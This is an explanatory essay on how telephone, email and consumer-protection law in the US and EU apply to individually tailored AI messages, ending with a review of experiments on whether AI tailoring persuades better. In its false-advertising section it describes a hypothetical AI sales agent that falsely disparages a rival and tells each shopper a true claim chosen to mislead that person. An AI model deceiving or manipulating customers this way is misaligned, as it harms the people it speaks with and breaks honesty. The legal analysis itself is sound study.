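The TCPA requires "prior express consent" before anyone calls a cellphone with an automatic telephone dialing system, or *autodialer*, or with an artificial or prerecorded voice. Emergencies and a few other cases are exempt. The FCC has treated texts as calls since 2003. A text has no voice, so it needs consent under this rule only if an autodialer sends it.

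The Act defines an autodialer as equipment that can store or produce phone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and then dial them. Such machines could call an emergency line by chance, or tie up every line at a business with sequential numbers. In a 2021 opinion quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court called them "a unique type of telemarketing equipment".

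The number of calls doesn't affect whether consent is needed. A single prerecorded call to a stranger's cellphone requires it, but a person can dial 500 strangers by hand and talk to them without it. People who knowingly give out their number for some purpose have generally consented to calls for that purpose, so a borrower who puts her number on a credit application has agreed to calls about the debt. Anyone who receives an unlawful call can sue for $500, so 20,000 such calls could cost a company $10 million. A court may triple the $500 if the caller broke the law knowingly.

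### Peer-to-peer texting

Political campaigns were texting strangers in bulk years before they had language models. In *peer-to-peer texting*, a campaign loads voters' numbers and a script into a platform, and a volunteer or employee presses send for each text and handles the replies. The Regulatory Review's *The Rise of the Political Text Message* credits Bernie Sanders's 2016 presidential campaign with popularizing the method through a platform called Hustle. By the 2018 midterms, according to Axios' *Why political text messages are flooding your phone*, personalized texts had become the most popular way for campaigns to reach voters.

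The platforms' owners worried that the FCC might treat their software as an autodialer. In 2018 their trade group, the P2P Alliance, asked the FCC to rule that texts sent this way fell outside the Act. The Republican National Committee supported the request and urged the FCC to "tread lightly" with political speech. Matt Tucker, a Florida man who opposed the request, told the FCC that one employee could easily send 30,000 texts an hour, which is about eight a second. The National Consumer Law Center and other consumer groups argued that human involvement in sending these texts was "so vanishingly small as to be meaningless".

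An FCC bureau sided with the platforms in *P2P Alliance Petition for Clarification* (June 2020). It said that sending to a large volume of numbers is "not probative" of whether equipment is an autodialer, and that a platform is not an autodialer if it can't send a text unless a person actively dials each number. The bureau did not check whether any real platform worked that way. Consumer groups had warned that spammers would switch to peer-to-peer systems to evade the Act, and the bureau replied that Congress had never meant to stop every type of call.

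Peer-to-peer texting platforms raised an early version of the problem with individually written AI messages, because they reached millions of people through what were formally exchanges between two people. The P2P Alliance had told the FCC that a sender could use the script, change it or write something new. The bureau based its decision on who dialed, not on the size of the audience or the wording. If a language model supplied the drafts, one employee working at Tucker's rate could send 20,000 different texts in 40 minutes without reading any of them.

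The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2020) appealed to the full Commission that July, saying that companies had invented these platforms to evade consumer protections. The appeal was pending for nearly six years, until the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Dismisses Eleven Petitions for Reconsideration* (2026) dismissed it in May 2026 along with ten other old filings, after none of the petitioners objected. Nine days later, Joe Shields raised much the same issue. He asked the FCC to declare that a system is an autodialer if it uses "a perfunctory human being" only to click send on thousands of texts an hour. The FCC took comments until October and does not appear to have ruled by early December.

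### The Supreme Court's narrow reading

Noah Duguid kept getting texts from Facebook warning him that someone had tried to log in to his account. He said he had no account, and he sued under the TCPA. His lawyers argued that any equipment that stores numbers and dials them automatically is an autodialer, whether or not it generates the numbers.

All nine justices ruled against Duguid in April 2021. According to SCOTUSblog's *Facebook Inc. v. Duguid*, the Court held that an autodialer must be able to store or produce numbers with a random or sequential number generator. Facebook's system didn't qualify because it sent alerts to particular numbers that Facebook had linked to accounts. The justices worried that Duguid's reading would cover nearly every modern cellphone and make ordinary owners liable for everyday use. Law & Crime reports Justice Sotomayor's complaint that his approach was much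 broader than the targeted remedy Congress had chosen.

After *Duguid*, it matters much less whether a person presses send. The 2020 ruling protected peer-to-peer platforms because a person dialed each number. A platform that messages voters from a list is now probably not an autodialer, even if it runs without human involvement.

### An AI agent that texts

Suppose a company that sells solar panels gives an AI agent access to property records. The agent picks 20,000 homeowners and texts each one a message it has written about their own roof. No employee chooses the recipients or reads the messages. Under *Duguid*, the autodialer rule probably doesn't require the company to get consent, because the agent takes the phone numbers from records and doesn't generate them.

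A homeowner's lawyer could argue that the definition refers to equipment with the "capacity" to generate and dial numbers, and that an agent that can write software could easily write a program to do so. But a phone owner could install such a program too, and the Court rejected a reading that would make ordinary phones into autodialers. The lawyer could also point out that language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the agent does use a random number generator. But it uses the generator to pick words, and in 2022 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, required the generator to produce the telephone numbers themselves.

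Tailoring does not affect this result, since the company could send all 20,000 homeowners the same message and still not need consent under the autodialer rule. The equipment test stopped covering most mass texting because senders now work from lists, which they would do with or without language models.

The company does have to respect the national do-not-call registry, which protects people who sign up from sales calls and, in the FCC's view, sales texts. Under the registry's relationship test, a company may contact someone on the list who bought from it in the past 18 months, made an inquiry in the past three months, or agreed to hear from it. Knowing the slope of a stranger's roof does not create such a relationship. Political parties and candidates are exempt, so federal telephone law would do very little to stop a candidate's agent from texting the same 20,000 people.

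### An AI agent that speaks

In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters got a call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice suggested that they skip the state's primary and save their votes for the general election. The next month, the FCC voted unanimously to confirm that the Act covers AI-generated voices and that calls using them need the recipient's consent, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026).

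If the solar company's agent phoned the homeowners instead of texting them, the company would therefore need consent for each call to a cellphone, even if it made only one. It could not argue that every conversation was different, because the rule depends on the voice, not on what it says. The company may need consent before the agent mentions a homeowner's roof in a call, even if the agent could text the same remark without consent.

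The rule covers only calls that the company makes. The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) explains that the Act's requirements don't extend to technology that answers incoming calls. The company could therefore text each homeowner a phone number and have the AI voice answer. A homeowner who calls has at least chosen to, although a text written to make her curious may have prompted her to.

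Courts no longer have to accept the FCC's interpretations of the TCPA. Seven federal appeals courts had treated those interpretations as binding on trial judges, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Why Does the TCPA Equal Chaos* (2025). The Supreme Court rejected that position 6–3 in June 2025. Under the new rule, as SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation* summarises it, trial judges in civil enforcement cases must interpret the law themselves while giving the agency's reading "appropriate respect".

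The ruling on AI voices should survive this fairly well, since a computer-generated voice is artificial in the ordinary sense. The idea that a text is a "call" looks more open to challenge, because Congress passed the Act before people commonly sent texts. If a judge rejected that idea, even randomly dialed texts would fall outside the consent rule. If the FCC granted Shields's petition, a judge could disregard the FCC's decision and would have to follow *Duguid*, under which the test is how a system gets its numbers, not how much thought the person clicking send gives to the message.

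### Labels for AI calls, and a request to drop consent

In August 2024 the FCC proposed that callers using AI-generated voices disclose this at the start of each call. When asking for consent, callers would also have to say that it might cover AI-generated calls. Senders of texts with AI-generated content would have to give a similar notice, but only if they used an autodialer. The rule would not have covered the solar company's texts, even though they were written entirely by a language model.

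*The Future of Political Texting*, from the political consultants' association AAPC, warned that the proposal might cover AI-drafted scripts that volunteers send by hand. The proposed definition of an AI-generated call was broad, but the FCC explained that a text would first have to come from an autodialer, which suggests that the proposal would not cover these messages.

The FCC does not appear to have adopted the proposal by early December 2026, and it has since put more effort into loosening its telephone rules. *Look Who's Calling* (Hutnik and Wainwright, 2025) reports that in October 2025 the FCC's three commissioners voted to seek comment on plans to "simplify, streamline, or eliminate" several of them. A year later the FCC changed how people withdraw consent. The law firm Wiley's *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* (2026) explains that,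 from 25 November, a caller may name one method, such as a website, and ignore requests made any other way. A clinic that named its website could lawfully keep calling a patient who had told its AI caller to stop, even if the software understood her, until she used the website.

A petition pending at the FCC, filed in August 2026 by the conservative group Club for Growth, would go further by letting callers use artificial voices, including AI-generated ones, for noncommercial political calls to cellphones without consent. The group proposed the same conditions that already apply to such calls to home landlines: at most three calls to a line in 30 days, an automated way to opt out, and a do-not-call list kept by each caller. It says the current rules chill political speech and that AI would help it reach voters in more languages.

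Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the FCC's three commissioners, told the Associated Press that the change would bring "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". The AP story, which ABC News ran as *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026), said a ruling could come as soon as late October. The FCC does not appear to have issued one before the election or in the month after it.

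Tailoring would do little to weaken the three-call limit, because the limit counts calls to each line regardless of what the caller says. But it only protects individuals from being pestered, and doesn't limit how many people a group can call. A group could comply while calling ten million voters three times each in a month and holding 30 million different conversations.

### Email

The main US law on commercial email, the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, doesn't require consent. According to Slawson's *Political Spam* (2024), the Act mainly requires marketers to include an unsubscribe link and avoid materially misleading headers, sender names and subject lines. It applies to "any" email whose primary purpose is to advertise a product or service, so there is no minimum volume. If the solar company emails 20,000 homeowners, each email needs a way to unsubscribe, as would an email to a single homeowner.

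The Act's criminal provisions do depend on the number of emails. For example, it is a crime to falsify the headers of "multiple" commercial emails, which means more than 100 in 24 hours, 1,000 in 30 days or 10,000 in a year. The emails don't have to resemble one another, so a spammer who forged the headers of 20,000 individually written emails in a day would be far above the limit.

Singapore's Spam Control Act requires unsolicited commercial messages sent in bulk to carry an advertising label and a way to unsubscribe. It uses the same three numbers to define bulk, but counts only messages with "the same or similar subject-matter". Tailoring the wording is less likely to defeat this test than the US election rule, which looks for a shared template or shared language. The solar company's emails might not have a sentence in common, but they are all about buying solar panels.

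A seller with more products could make better use of the gap. If an online shop's agent emailed one person about a tent and another about a kettle, the shop could argue that the emails dealt with different subjects. The regulator could answer that both advertised the same shop. The more products an agent can choose from, the harder it is to identify what the messages have in common besides the sender.

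CAN-SPAM has no such weakness, but Slawson thinks it achieved little, citing research suggesting that it had little discernible effect on the volume or character of unsolicited email. The act also excludes political email, apparently because its drafters feared a First Amendment challenge, and it overrides most state laws on commercial email except those against falsity or deception. Slawson wants Congress to require every unsolicited mass email, including political email, to begin its subject line with "ADV", and to require each sender to use only one name. Congress would then have to define "mass", and a simple numerical threshold like the one in CAN-SPAM's criminal provisions would include individually written emails.

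### Limits set by phone and email companies

Private companies already limit bulk messages by sender. The large US phone carriers expect organisations to register, usually with a company called The Campaign Registry, if they use software to text from ordinary ten-digit numbers. The organisation gives its name, describes the purpose of each set of texts and supplies a few samples. T-Mobile then caps how many texts it delivers for that organisation each day, and AT&T limits how many it accepts per minute. The carriers generally apply these rules to peer-to-peer platforms too, regardless of who presses send.

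Under these limits, the solar company's texts count as 20,000 messages from one sender, even if no two are alike. The samples are less useful, since a carrier can learn little about the other 19,995 texts from five about five different roofs. Complaints still help, because the carrier can trace them to the same sender.

Google has a similar rule for email. Since February 2024, anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts has had to prove that the mail comes from the stated domain, offer one-click unsubscribing from marketing emails and keep spam complaints low. Google counts all the mail from a domain together, regardless of content.

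A sender can try to get around such limits by dividing its messages among several companies or domains, so an accurate count depends on checking who is sending them. In April 2026 the FCC proposed requiring phone companies to do more to vet the customers who place calls on their networks, with penalties for each illegal call. Carr (2026), in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, said that some providers "do the bare minimum (or worse)" and had become complicit in illegal robocalls. The proposal concerns calls, but a carrier would have to do the same kind of checking to stop someone from spreading 20,000 texts across ten shell companies.

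## False advertising and unfair selling

Telephone and email rules mostly cover how a seller may contact people, while consumer law covers whether the seller tells them the truth. A lie to one customer doesn't always break consumer law. In the United States, a business that sues over a rival's false claims has to show that the claims were advertising or promotion. A consumer who sues in New York has to show that the seller's conduct could affect other people too. EU law has no such condition. Almost everywhere, though, courts judge a claim by its likely effect on a reasonable or average person, a test that fits poorly when a language model has written the claim for a particular person.

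Suppose a company sells an air purifier through an AI agent on its website. The agent has 100,000 conversations in a year, and no two are the same. In some, it falsely says that a rival's purifier gives off ozone.

### When a sales conversation is advertising

The Lanham Act, the main federal law on trademarks and false advertising, lets the rival sue over misrepresentations "in commercial advertising or promotion". Shoppers can't use it. Many courts have interpreted the phrase with a test from *Gordon & Breach Science Publishers v. AIP* (1994), in which a journal publisher accused two physics organisations of using a flattering survey to promote their own journals. The New York trial court held that a statement must be:

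- commercial speech
- by a competitor of the business that is suing
- meant to influence consumers to buy the speaker's goods or services
- spread widely enough among the relevant buyers to count as advertising or promotion in that industry

The second condition is now doubtful, because the U.S. Supreme Court held in 2014 that the two businesses need not compete directly. The fourth matters most for the AI agent. How widely a message must spread varies by industry, and there is no fixed number. The court cited one case in which phone calls to colleagues and friends were enough, because theatre bookers promote their services by word of mouth. In another case, a single private letter to a licensor in the sports-cap business was not enough.

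Personal sales pitches divided judges more sharply. In *First Health Group Corp. v. Bce Emergis Corporation*, a dispute between two companies that negotiate hospital discounts, Easterbrook (2001) described advertising as promotion "to anonymous recipients, as distinguished from face-to-face communication". He also quoted an earlier opinion that called it "prefabricated promotional material" and doubted that judges should have replaced Congress's words with the four-part test. These remarks did not decide the case, because the court assumed that some of the defendant's material was advertising and ruled against First Health for not showing that any of it was false or misleading.

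Easterbrook's definition would give the purifier company a good defence. The company's agent talks to one shopper at a time and composes each reply on the spot, so nothing is prefabricated. The rival could answer that the shoppers are anonymous, unlike the hospital executives in *First Health*, who were negotiating contracts in person.

The same appeals court took a broader view in *Neuros v. KTurbo* (2012). KTurbo's chief executive had toured the engineering firms that choose air blowers for sewage plants, showing slides that accused Neuros of fraud. The trial judge dismissed the Lanham Act claim, partly because no member of the general public had seen the slides. Judge Posner replied that the general public doesn't buy such blowers. He took promotion to mean "a systematic communicative endeavor to persuade possible customers", with or without publication or broadcast. Tushnet (2012) welcomed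 the end of the anonymity standard in *Seventh Circuit fixes outlier "advertising or promotion" rule*, calling the standard poorly reasoned.

Tushnet (2015) describes a federal court in Wisconsin that still relied on *First Health* to reject a claim about statements made to specific customers. In a later case, a court held that a flooring company's emails and conversations with customers fell outside the Act. Tushnet (2018), in *Buckeye Int'l, Inc. v. Schmidt Custom Floors, Inc*, objected that the court should have asked whether the emails were individualized or a mass mailing. The AI agent's conversations are individualized, but they are also mass communication.

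Under *Neuros*, the agent's work looks like a systematic effort to persuade customers, but the rival would still have to show that the ozone claim itself had spread far enough. In the Second Circuit's *Fashion Boutique of Short Hills v. Fendi USA* (2002), a New Jersey shop that sold Fendi goods blamed its collapse on staff at Fendi's own New York store, who had told customers that the shop's stock was inferior or fake. The shop's mailing list had more than 8,000 people, but the trial judge found only about a dozen remarks that she could consider. She also noted that staff had criticised the shop only after customers mentioned it. The appeals court upheld her ruling against the shop, and later courts have quoted its requirement of an "organized campaign to penetrate the relevant market".

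If the agent mentioned ozone in 30 of its 100,000 conversations, the rival would have much the same problem as the New Jersey shop. But if the company had instructed the agent to bring up ozone whenever a shopper named the rival, that instruction would be good evidence of an organized campaign. The wording probably wouldn't have to match, because the trial judge seems to have counted "fake" and "inferior" together. The company might argue that its agent, like Fendi's staff, only answers questions, but that is less convincing for software meant to steer a conversation towards a sale. If the company kept transcripts, the rival would also have better evidence than the New Jersey shop, which had to rely on nine undercover investigators and the memories of 40 customers.

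### New York's consumer-oriented test

New York lets people sue over deceptive business practices under section 349 of its General Business Law. The leading case, usually called *Oswego*, began when two union funds opened savings accounts at Marine Midland Bank. A branch manager gave them signature cards for profit-making businesses, whose accounts could not earn interest on more than $100,000. The funds were exempt from that limit and said the mistake had cost them about $30,000.

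In *Pension Fund v. Marine Bank*, Kaye (1995) held for the state's highest court that anyone suing under section 349 must show "consumer-oriented" conduct. The seller need not have repeated the deception, but the conduct must affect consumers at large. A private deal, such as a negotiation to rent Shea Stadium, doesn't qualify. The bank's conduct qualified because it had treated the funds like any customer opening an account and had given them its standard documents.

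The purifier company could cite two later decisions to argue that each of its 100,000 conversations was specific to one shopper. In 2014 an appeals court rejected a claim by borrowers whose lender had told them they must fall behind on their mortgage to qualify for easier terms. The court explained that the conduct "was specific to them", as quoted by the law firm Schlam Stone. In March 2026 a court repeated that a single transaction "tailored to meet the purchaser's wishes and requirements" is not consumer-oriented, according to New York Civil Practice's *Commercial litigation* (2026).

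A court would probably reject that argument for most of them. The 2026 ruling is about tailored transactions, and the company sells everyone the same purifier on the same terms. Anyone can open the chat, just as anyone could walk into the bank, and the company's instructions to the model serve much the same purpose as the bank's standard documents. The scale of the operation should also help the shoppers. In New York Courts' *Oral Argument Transcript* (2020), from a case about a health plan offered to some 600,000 people, a judge asked where to draw the line for facts that fell between *Oswego* and a private deal. The court later ruled that the insurer's alleged conduct was consumer-oriented.

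A falsehood that the model generates only once is harder to classify. If a promise of a lifetime refund appears in only one shopper's conversation, it looks specific to her. She could reply that *Oswego* doesn't require repetition and that any shopper might have received the same promise. To support the second point, she could hold similar conversations with the agent, but her case would be weaker if the promise never came up again.

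New York recently dropped the condition for its attorney general and then restored it. The New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 348*, since repealed, had called such limits "atextual exceptions" imposed by courts. Hinshaw's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment to the New York FAIR Business Practices* (2026) explains that an amendment signed on 27 March 2026 brought the condition back. The attorney general kept new powers, unavailable to private plaintiffs, over unfair and abusive practices.

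### One false statement to one consumer

In 2010 a Hungarian cable television customer, Mr Szabó, wanted to cancel his contract and asked his provider, UPC, what period his last bill covered. UPC told him the period ended on 10 February 2011, but the correct date was 10 January. He timed his cancellation to the date UPC gave him and received a bill for a further 5,243 forints, or about €20. The consumer authority fined UPC 25,000 forints, but a Budapest court overturned the fine, reasoning that a clerical error affecting one client was not a "practice".

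In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), the European Court of Justice held that misleading a single consumer once can count as an unfair commercial practice. Lexgo notes that the judges went against the opinion of the Advocate General, who advises the court. The EU directive on unfair commercial practices sets no minimum for how often a trader misleads people or how many people are affected. The judges added that a consumer would find it extremely difficult to prove that a company had harmed others. This applies even more strongly to tailored messages, because a shopper can't see what the AI agent told anyone else.

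The purifier company would therefore break EU law whenever its agent gave a consumer false information that was likely to change her decision, even if nobody intended it. If that happened once in every 1,000 conversations, the company would commit 100 breaches a year. The fines might still be modest, since the court said national authorities could consider frequency, intent and harm when setting penalties.

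The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer law, doesn't require wide distribution either. Its policy statement on deception lists false spoken claims as a deceptive practice and cites a case in which a sales representative misrepresented why he had contacted customers (FTC, 1983). The FTC considers the entire transaction or course of dealing, which for the AI agent would presumably mean the whole conversation. But it can bring a case only if it believes this would serve the public interest, so it is unlikely to sue over one misled shopper. She can't sue under the FTC Act herself. The FTC would probably look for a pattern across the 100,000 conversations, and it can demand the company's records to find one.

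### A reasonable person and a message for one reader

A tailored message can also mislead someone with a statement that is true for most people. Suppose the purifier traps dust and pollen but not fumes. In most homes it needs one $50 filter a year, and it cleans the air in a small bedroom in ten minutes. The agent chats with three shoppers and tells each whatever seems most likely to lead to a sale.

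| Shopper | The agent's claim | What the shopper doesn't realise |
|---|---|---|
| A woman who has said that paint fumes set off her asthma | It traps 99% of the particles that commonly trigger asthma | It does nothing about fumes |
| A man who has said that he smokes heavily and is short of money | A $50 filter lasts a year in most homes | Smoke will clog each filter in two months, so he will spend $300 a year |
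| A new father worried about his baby's lungs | It cleans the air in a typical baby's room in ten minutes | His baby sleeps in a studio flat four times that size, which he hasn't mentioned |

If the company printed all three claims on the box, they would serve most buyers well, and a court might find nothing deceptive. But the agent sends each claim to someone whom that claim misleads. Nobody at the company has to plan this. A model that learns from its sales might send claims about asthma to people with asthma because they respond to those claims.

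Under the usual standard, sellers aren't liable just because a few eccentric readers misunderstand an ad. The FTC's policy statement quotes a 1963 decision about people who believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. A bakery can use the name without deceiving anyone, because only an insignificant and unrepresentative part of its audience will misunderstand. But an AI agent could work out which shoppers believe this and mention Danish pastry only to them. Those shoppers would then be the whole audience, so the bakery would struggle to argue that they were unrepresentative of it.

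When a seller aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. The agency presumes that a reading is reasonable if the seller intended it. Its examples are large groups, such as children, the elderly and the terminally ill, but the same reasoning could cover a smaller group, such as people whose asthma reacts to fumes. The presumption is less useful if a model generated the claim without the seller's direction, although the FTC doesn't have to prove intent to show deception.

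*Oswego* offers a sensible way to separate the three shoppers. Kaye wrote that businesses need not find out each consumer's needs, but that the position is quite different when a business alone has material information and fails to provide it. The woman told the agent about the fumes, and the company knew that its purifier couldn't trap them. The smoker has a similar argument, but the father's is weaker because the agent didn't know where his baby slept. A court could apply this by imagining a reasonable person in the shopper's position and holding the company to whatever the agent had learned about her. This would protect an honest seller from misunderstandings it could not foresee, and a company that collected more personal information would be responsible for more.

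The EU directive judges a commercial practice by its effect on the average consumer "whom it reaches or to whom it is addressed" or, if the trader directs the practice at a group, on the average member of that group. It also covers statements that are factually correct but likely to deceive. For a message sent to one woman, a court could consider its effect on an average person whose asthma reacts to fumes. The company might reply that the average consumer is reasonably observant and would have checked the specifications. In *UPC* the court dismissed a similar argument, that Mr Szabó could have found the right date elsewhere. But UPC had given him false information, whereas the purifier company's claims are literally true.

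New York's attorney general may also be able to use the state's ban on abusive practices. The ban follows federal law, under which a practice can be abusive if it takes unreasonable advantage of a consumer's lack of understanding. This standard fits the smoker's case fairly well, though the attorney general would still have to show that the conduct was consumer-oriented.

### Recent cases and advertising inside chatbots

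In August 2025 the FTC (2025) sued Air AI, which sold AI sales agents to small businesses, accusing it of false claims about earnings and refunds. Its advertising promised savings from "replacing existing or future sales representatives with AI agents", according to the complaint as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025). CFO Dive reports that the complaint put customers' losses at roughly $19 million and that the operators agreed to pay $50,000 for consumer relief. The case concerned what Air AI said about its agents, so it offers little guidance on what an agent may say to shoppers.

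A lawsuit against OpenAI may be a closer example. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports that eight states, including Iowa, Arizona and Montana, allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and exposed vulnerable users to harmful conversations. The complaints concern safety more than selling, but ChatGPT's conversations also differ from user to user, so the courts may have to decide how far a state can rely on some of them to prove a case about the whole service.

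Advertising is also moving into chatbots. Kopp surveyed nine technology companies and found that seven, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, were confirmed or likely to be showing advertisements in AI chats, using chats to target advertisements elsewhere, or both. She argues that people are unlikely to recognise an advertisement inside a conversation they trust. The FTC has challenged disguised advertisements before, including some made to look like news stories and book reviews. If a chatbot hid that companies had paid for its recommendations, the FTC could make the same objection to every recommendation, even if the chatbot worded each one differently.

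A competitor who disputed the content of those recommendations would have more to prove. Paid placement in a service with millions of users looks much more like advertising than a remark in a shop does, so it should meet the Lanham Act's first requirement more easily. But the competitor would still need to show what the chatbot had told people and how often. If the chatbot wrote each recommendation itself, even the advertiser might not know this, and the competitor would have to get the conversations from the company that runs the chatbot.

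## Whether tailoring makes a written message more persuasive

Much of the concern about tailored mail assumes that a message fitted to its reader persuades better than one sent to everybody. Researchers have tested this with language models since 2023, with mixed results. AI-written messages usually persuade people, but untailored ones often work about as well as tailored ones. However, the experiments have been too small to rule out a slight advantage for tailoring, which could matter a lot to a sender with a million recipients.

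### Choosing the right comparison

Suppose a charity could send one appeal to everyone on its list or have a language model write a different appeal for each person. The gain from tailoring is the effect of the tailored appeals minus the effect of the best single appeal. If the best single appeal would persuade 6% of recipients to give and the tailored appeals would persuade 7%, the gain is one percentage point.

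Other comparisons make the gain look bigger. If nobody gives unasked, the tailored appeals beat no appeal by seven points, but a single good letter sent to everyone would have achieved six of those. They beat a poor letter that persuades 3% by four points, but three of those reflect how poor the letter was. Many senders can avoid sending a poor letter because they test their messages first. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 such tests from 2018 and 2020, in which 51 US campaigns tried out 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people.

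Researchers also use mismatched messages, which a model tailors to somebody unlike the reader. These help because a tailored message may differ from a general one in ways unrelated to fit. For instance, a model might write more vividly when addressing a particular person. If an appeal written for a religious grandmother works just as well on a young atheist, its fit with the reader can't explain its success. But comparing matched and mismatched messages can overstate the gain from tailoring, because a mismatched message may put people off. Kloiber's mismatched letter thanked Mike McKinley's wife for a nursing career she never had, and a plain letter would probably have annoyed McKinley less.

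Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, made all these comparisons in one experiment with 8,587 Americans. ("Microtargeting" is the usual term in political science for both targeting and tailoring based on personal data.) Some participants read nothing. The others read an argument of about 200 words, written by GPT-4, for a position on one of four issues. The argument was either general, tailored to the reader or tailored to somebody else. Compared with the group that read nothing, average support for the position was 6.20 points higher after a general argument, 4.83 points higher after one tailored to the reader and 3.12 points higher after one tailored to somebody else.

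| Tailored argument compared with | Difference in support |
|---|---|
| No argument | 4.83 points higher |
| A mismatched argument | 1.71 points higher |
| A general argument | 1.37 points lower |

Only the first difference is too large to be explained by chance. A general argument did at least as well as a tailored one, so someone who saw only that row would overestimate the benefit of tailoring.

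### The early experiments

Tappin and colleagues (2023) ran one of the largest early experiments, using video advertisements written without AI. According to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, they made advertisements about a US immigration bill and universal basic income, and showed them to more than 23,000 people to learn which worked best overall and which worked best with different kinds of people. They then showed more than 5,000 others the overall winner, a random advertisement, or one that a statistical model had picked for that person. At best, the picked advertisements were 70% more effective than the overall winner, so if the winner had raised support by three points, they would have raised it by about five. The advantage varied a lot between the two policies, and picking by one characteristic, such as party, worked as well as using several.

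This is fairly strong evidence, because the single advertisement had already won a test. But the gain came from choosing among finished advertisements, so an election campaign could get the same gain by sorting voters into the buckets that Kloiber criticised. Everyone in a bucket would get the same message, and a regulator could still count the copies.

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, had language models write the messages. They ran seven studies with 1,788 participants, mostly tailoring the messages to personality. One prompt asked for an iPhone advertisement for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic", and another for someone "reserved and quiet". People tended to prefer the version that suited them, and the effect was statistically significant in 20 of 33 tests. Most of these tests compared messages written for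 different kinds of people, so, as Matz and colleagues acknowledge, they can't show whether the suitable message was more persuasive than an untailored one or the unsuitable message was less persuasive.

Their last study did include general advertisements. The researchers already knew the personalities of its 297 participants, and ChatGPT wrote each of them an advertisement for a weekend in Rome based on their most pronounced trait. People who saw a tailored version first said they would pay $117 more for the trip than people who saw a general version first. For Nike sneakers the difference was about $5, which could easily be due to chance. The general advertisements came from a one-line prompt, and nobody had tested them to find the best, so the $117 probably overstates the gain over the best general advertisement.

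*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) reports four British studies of 440 to 804 participants each. Participants rated how persuasive political advertisements were and answered questions about their openness to new experiences. They gave slightly higher ratings to advertisements that suited their level of openness. The effect was smaller for advertisements rewritten by ChatGPT than for the original Facebook ones, and it was just short of statistically significant for those rewritten by the older GPT-3.

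Simchon and his co-authors estimated that replacing a typically mismatched advertisement with a perfectly matched one would persuade another 2,490 of every 100,000 readers. By "persuade" they meant moving a reader's rating of the advertisement past the middle of a five-point scale, which is far less than changing a vote. The estimate also does not show whether tailored advertisements persuade more people than a good general one, because the studies did not include one.

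In Hackenburg and Margetts's study, tailored arguments on digital privacy seemed to beat general ones, by 8.02 points to 6.37, but mismatched arguments did just as well, at 8.03, which suggests that matching the argument to the reader did not cause the gain. On sanctions against China, the general arguments were clearly better than the tailored ones, by 11.94 points to 7.29. Giving GPT-4 nine facts about the reader worked no better than giving it one. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports much the same pattern from two further experiments, in which AI-written messages generally shifted attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points and tailoring had no demonstrable advantage over a single general message.

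### Why the results disagree

The choice of comparison explains much of the difference between the studies' results. Matz and Simchon mostly compared messages that suited the reader with messages that didn't. Hackenburg and Margetts's tailored arguments also did better on that comparison, though not by a reliable margin. The tailored arguments had no advantage over general ones.

The subject of the message probably matters too, because tailoring can only help if different people respond to different things. An advertisement for a weekend in Rome can emphasize museums to one person and bars to another, but the best argument for sanctions may be the same for nearly everybody. *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion* proposes sorting studies by the personal data they use, the complexity of the tailoring and the way people receive the message. An advertisement based on one personality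 trait differs widely from a policy argument based on nine demographic facts in all three respects.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may also have tailored badly, either by misjudging what particular groups believe or by writing for a stereotype of each group. They told it not to mention the reader's personal details, because they wanted the tailoring to go unnoticed. Kloiber's app mentioned such details when it praised Diane Arnson Svarlien's translations of Euripides, so the experiment is limited evidence about letters like his.

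Teeny and Matz warned against treating the result as conclusive, and Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*. Hackenburg and Margetts had tested one model with one style of prompt, and had said that later models might tailor better. Models have improved greatly since then, but better models also write better general messages. The gain from tailoring is the difference in persuasiveness between tailored and general messages, so it may not have grown.

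### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

No one has yet produced a reliable average for the effect of AI tailoring on persuasion. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) identified only one study that explicitly tailored its messages. There is more research on tailoring in general. According to Simchon and his co-authors, Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues (2022) reviewed it and found a correlation of 0.17 between matching messages to recipients and persuasion, so matching accounted for about 3% of the variation in how people responded. Psychologists still disagree about how much of that effect would remain if matched messages were compared with neutral ones.

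The most useful recent experiments are about giving to charity. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, showed each participant six short posts asking for donations to real cancer charities. Either people or GPT-4.5 wrote the posts. They were general, tailored to the participant's age, sex, politics and religiosity, or tailored to someone with opposite characteristics. Participants could keep a 10-cent bonus or divide it among the charities.

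In the first experiment, with 658 participants, tailored posts raised no more money than general ones. In the second, with 642, each tailored post received 13.7% of the bonus on average, nearly a quarter more than the 11.1% each general post received. The AI-written posts were the same in both experiments, so the difference in results must come from the new human-written posts, the new participants or chance. The gain in the second experiment is for human-written and AI-written posts together, and the researchers found no sign that tailoring helped one more than the other.

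Participants saw all six posts together and had a fixed sum to divide, so any extra money for a charity with a tailored post could have come from the other charities. The result is useful to a charity competing for donations, but it doesn't show that tailoring would increase total giving.

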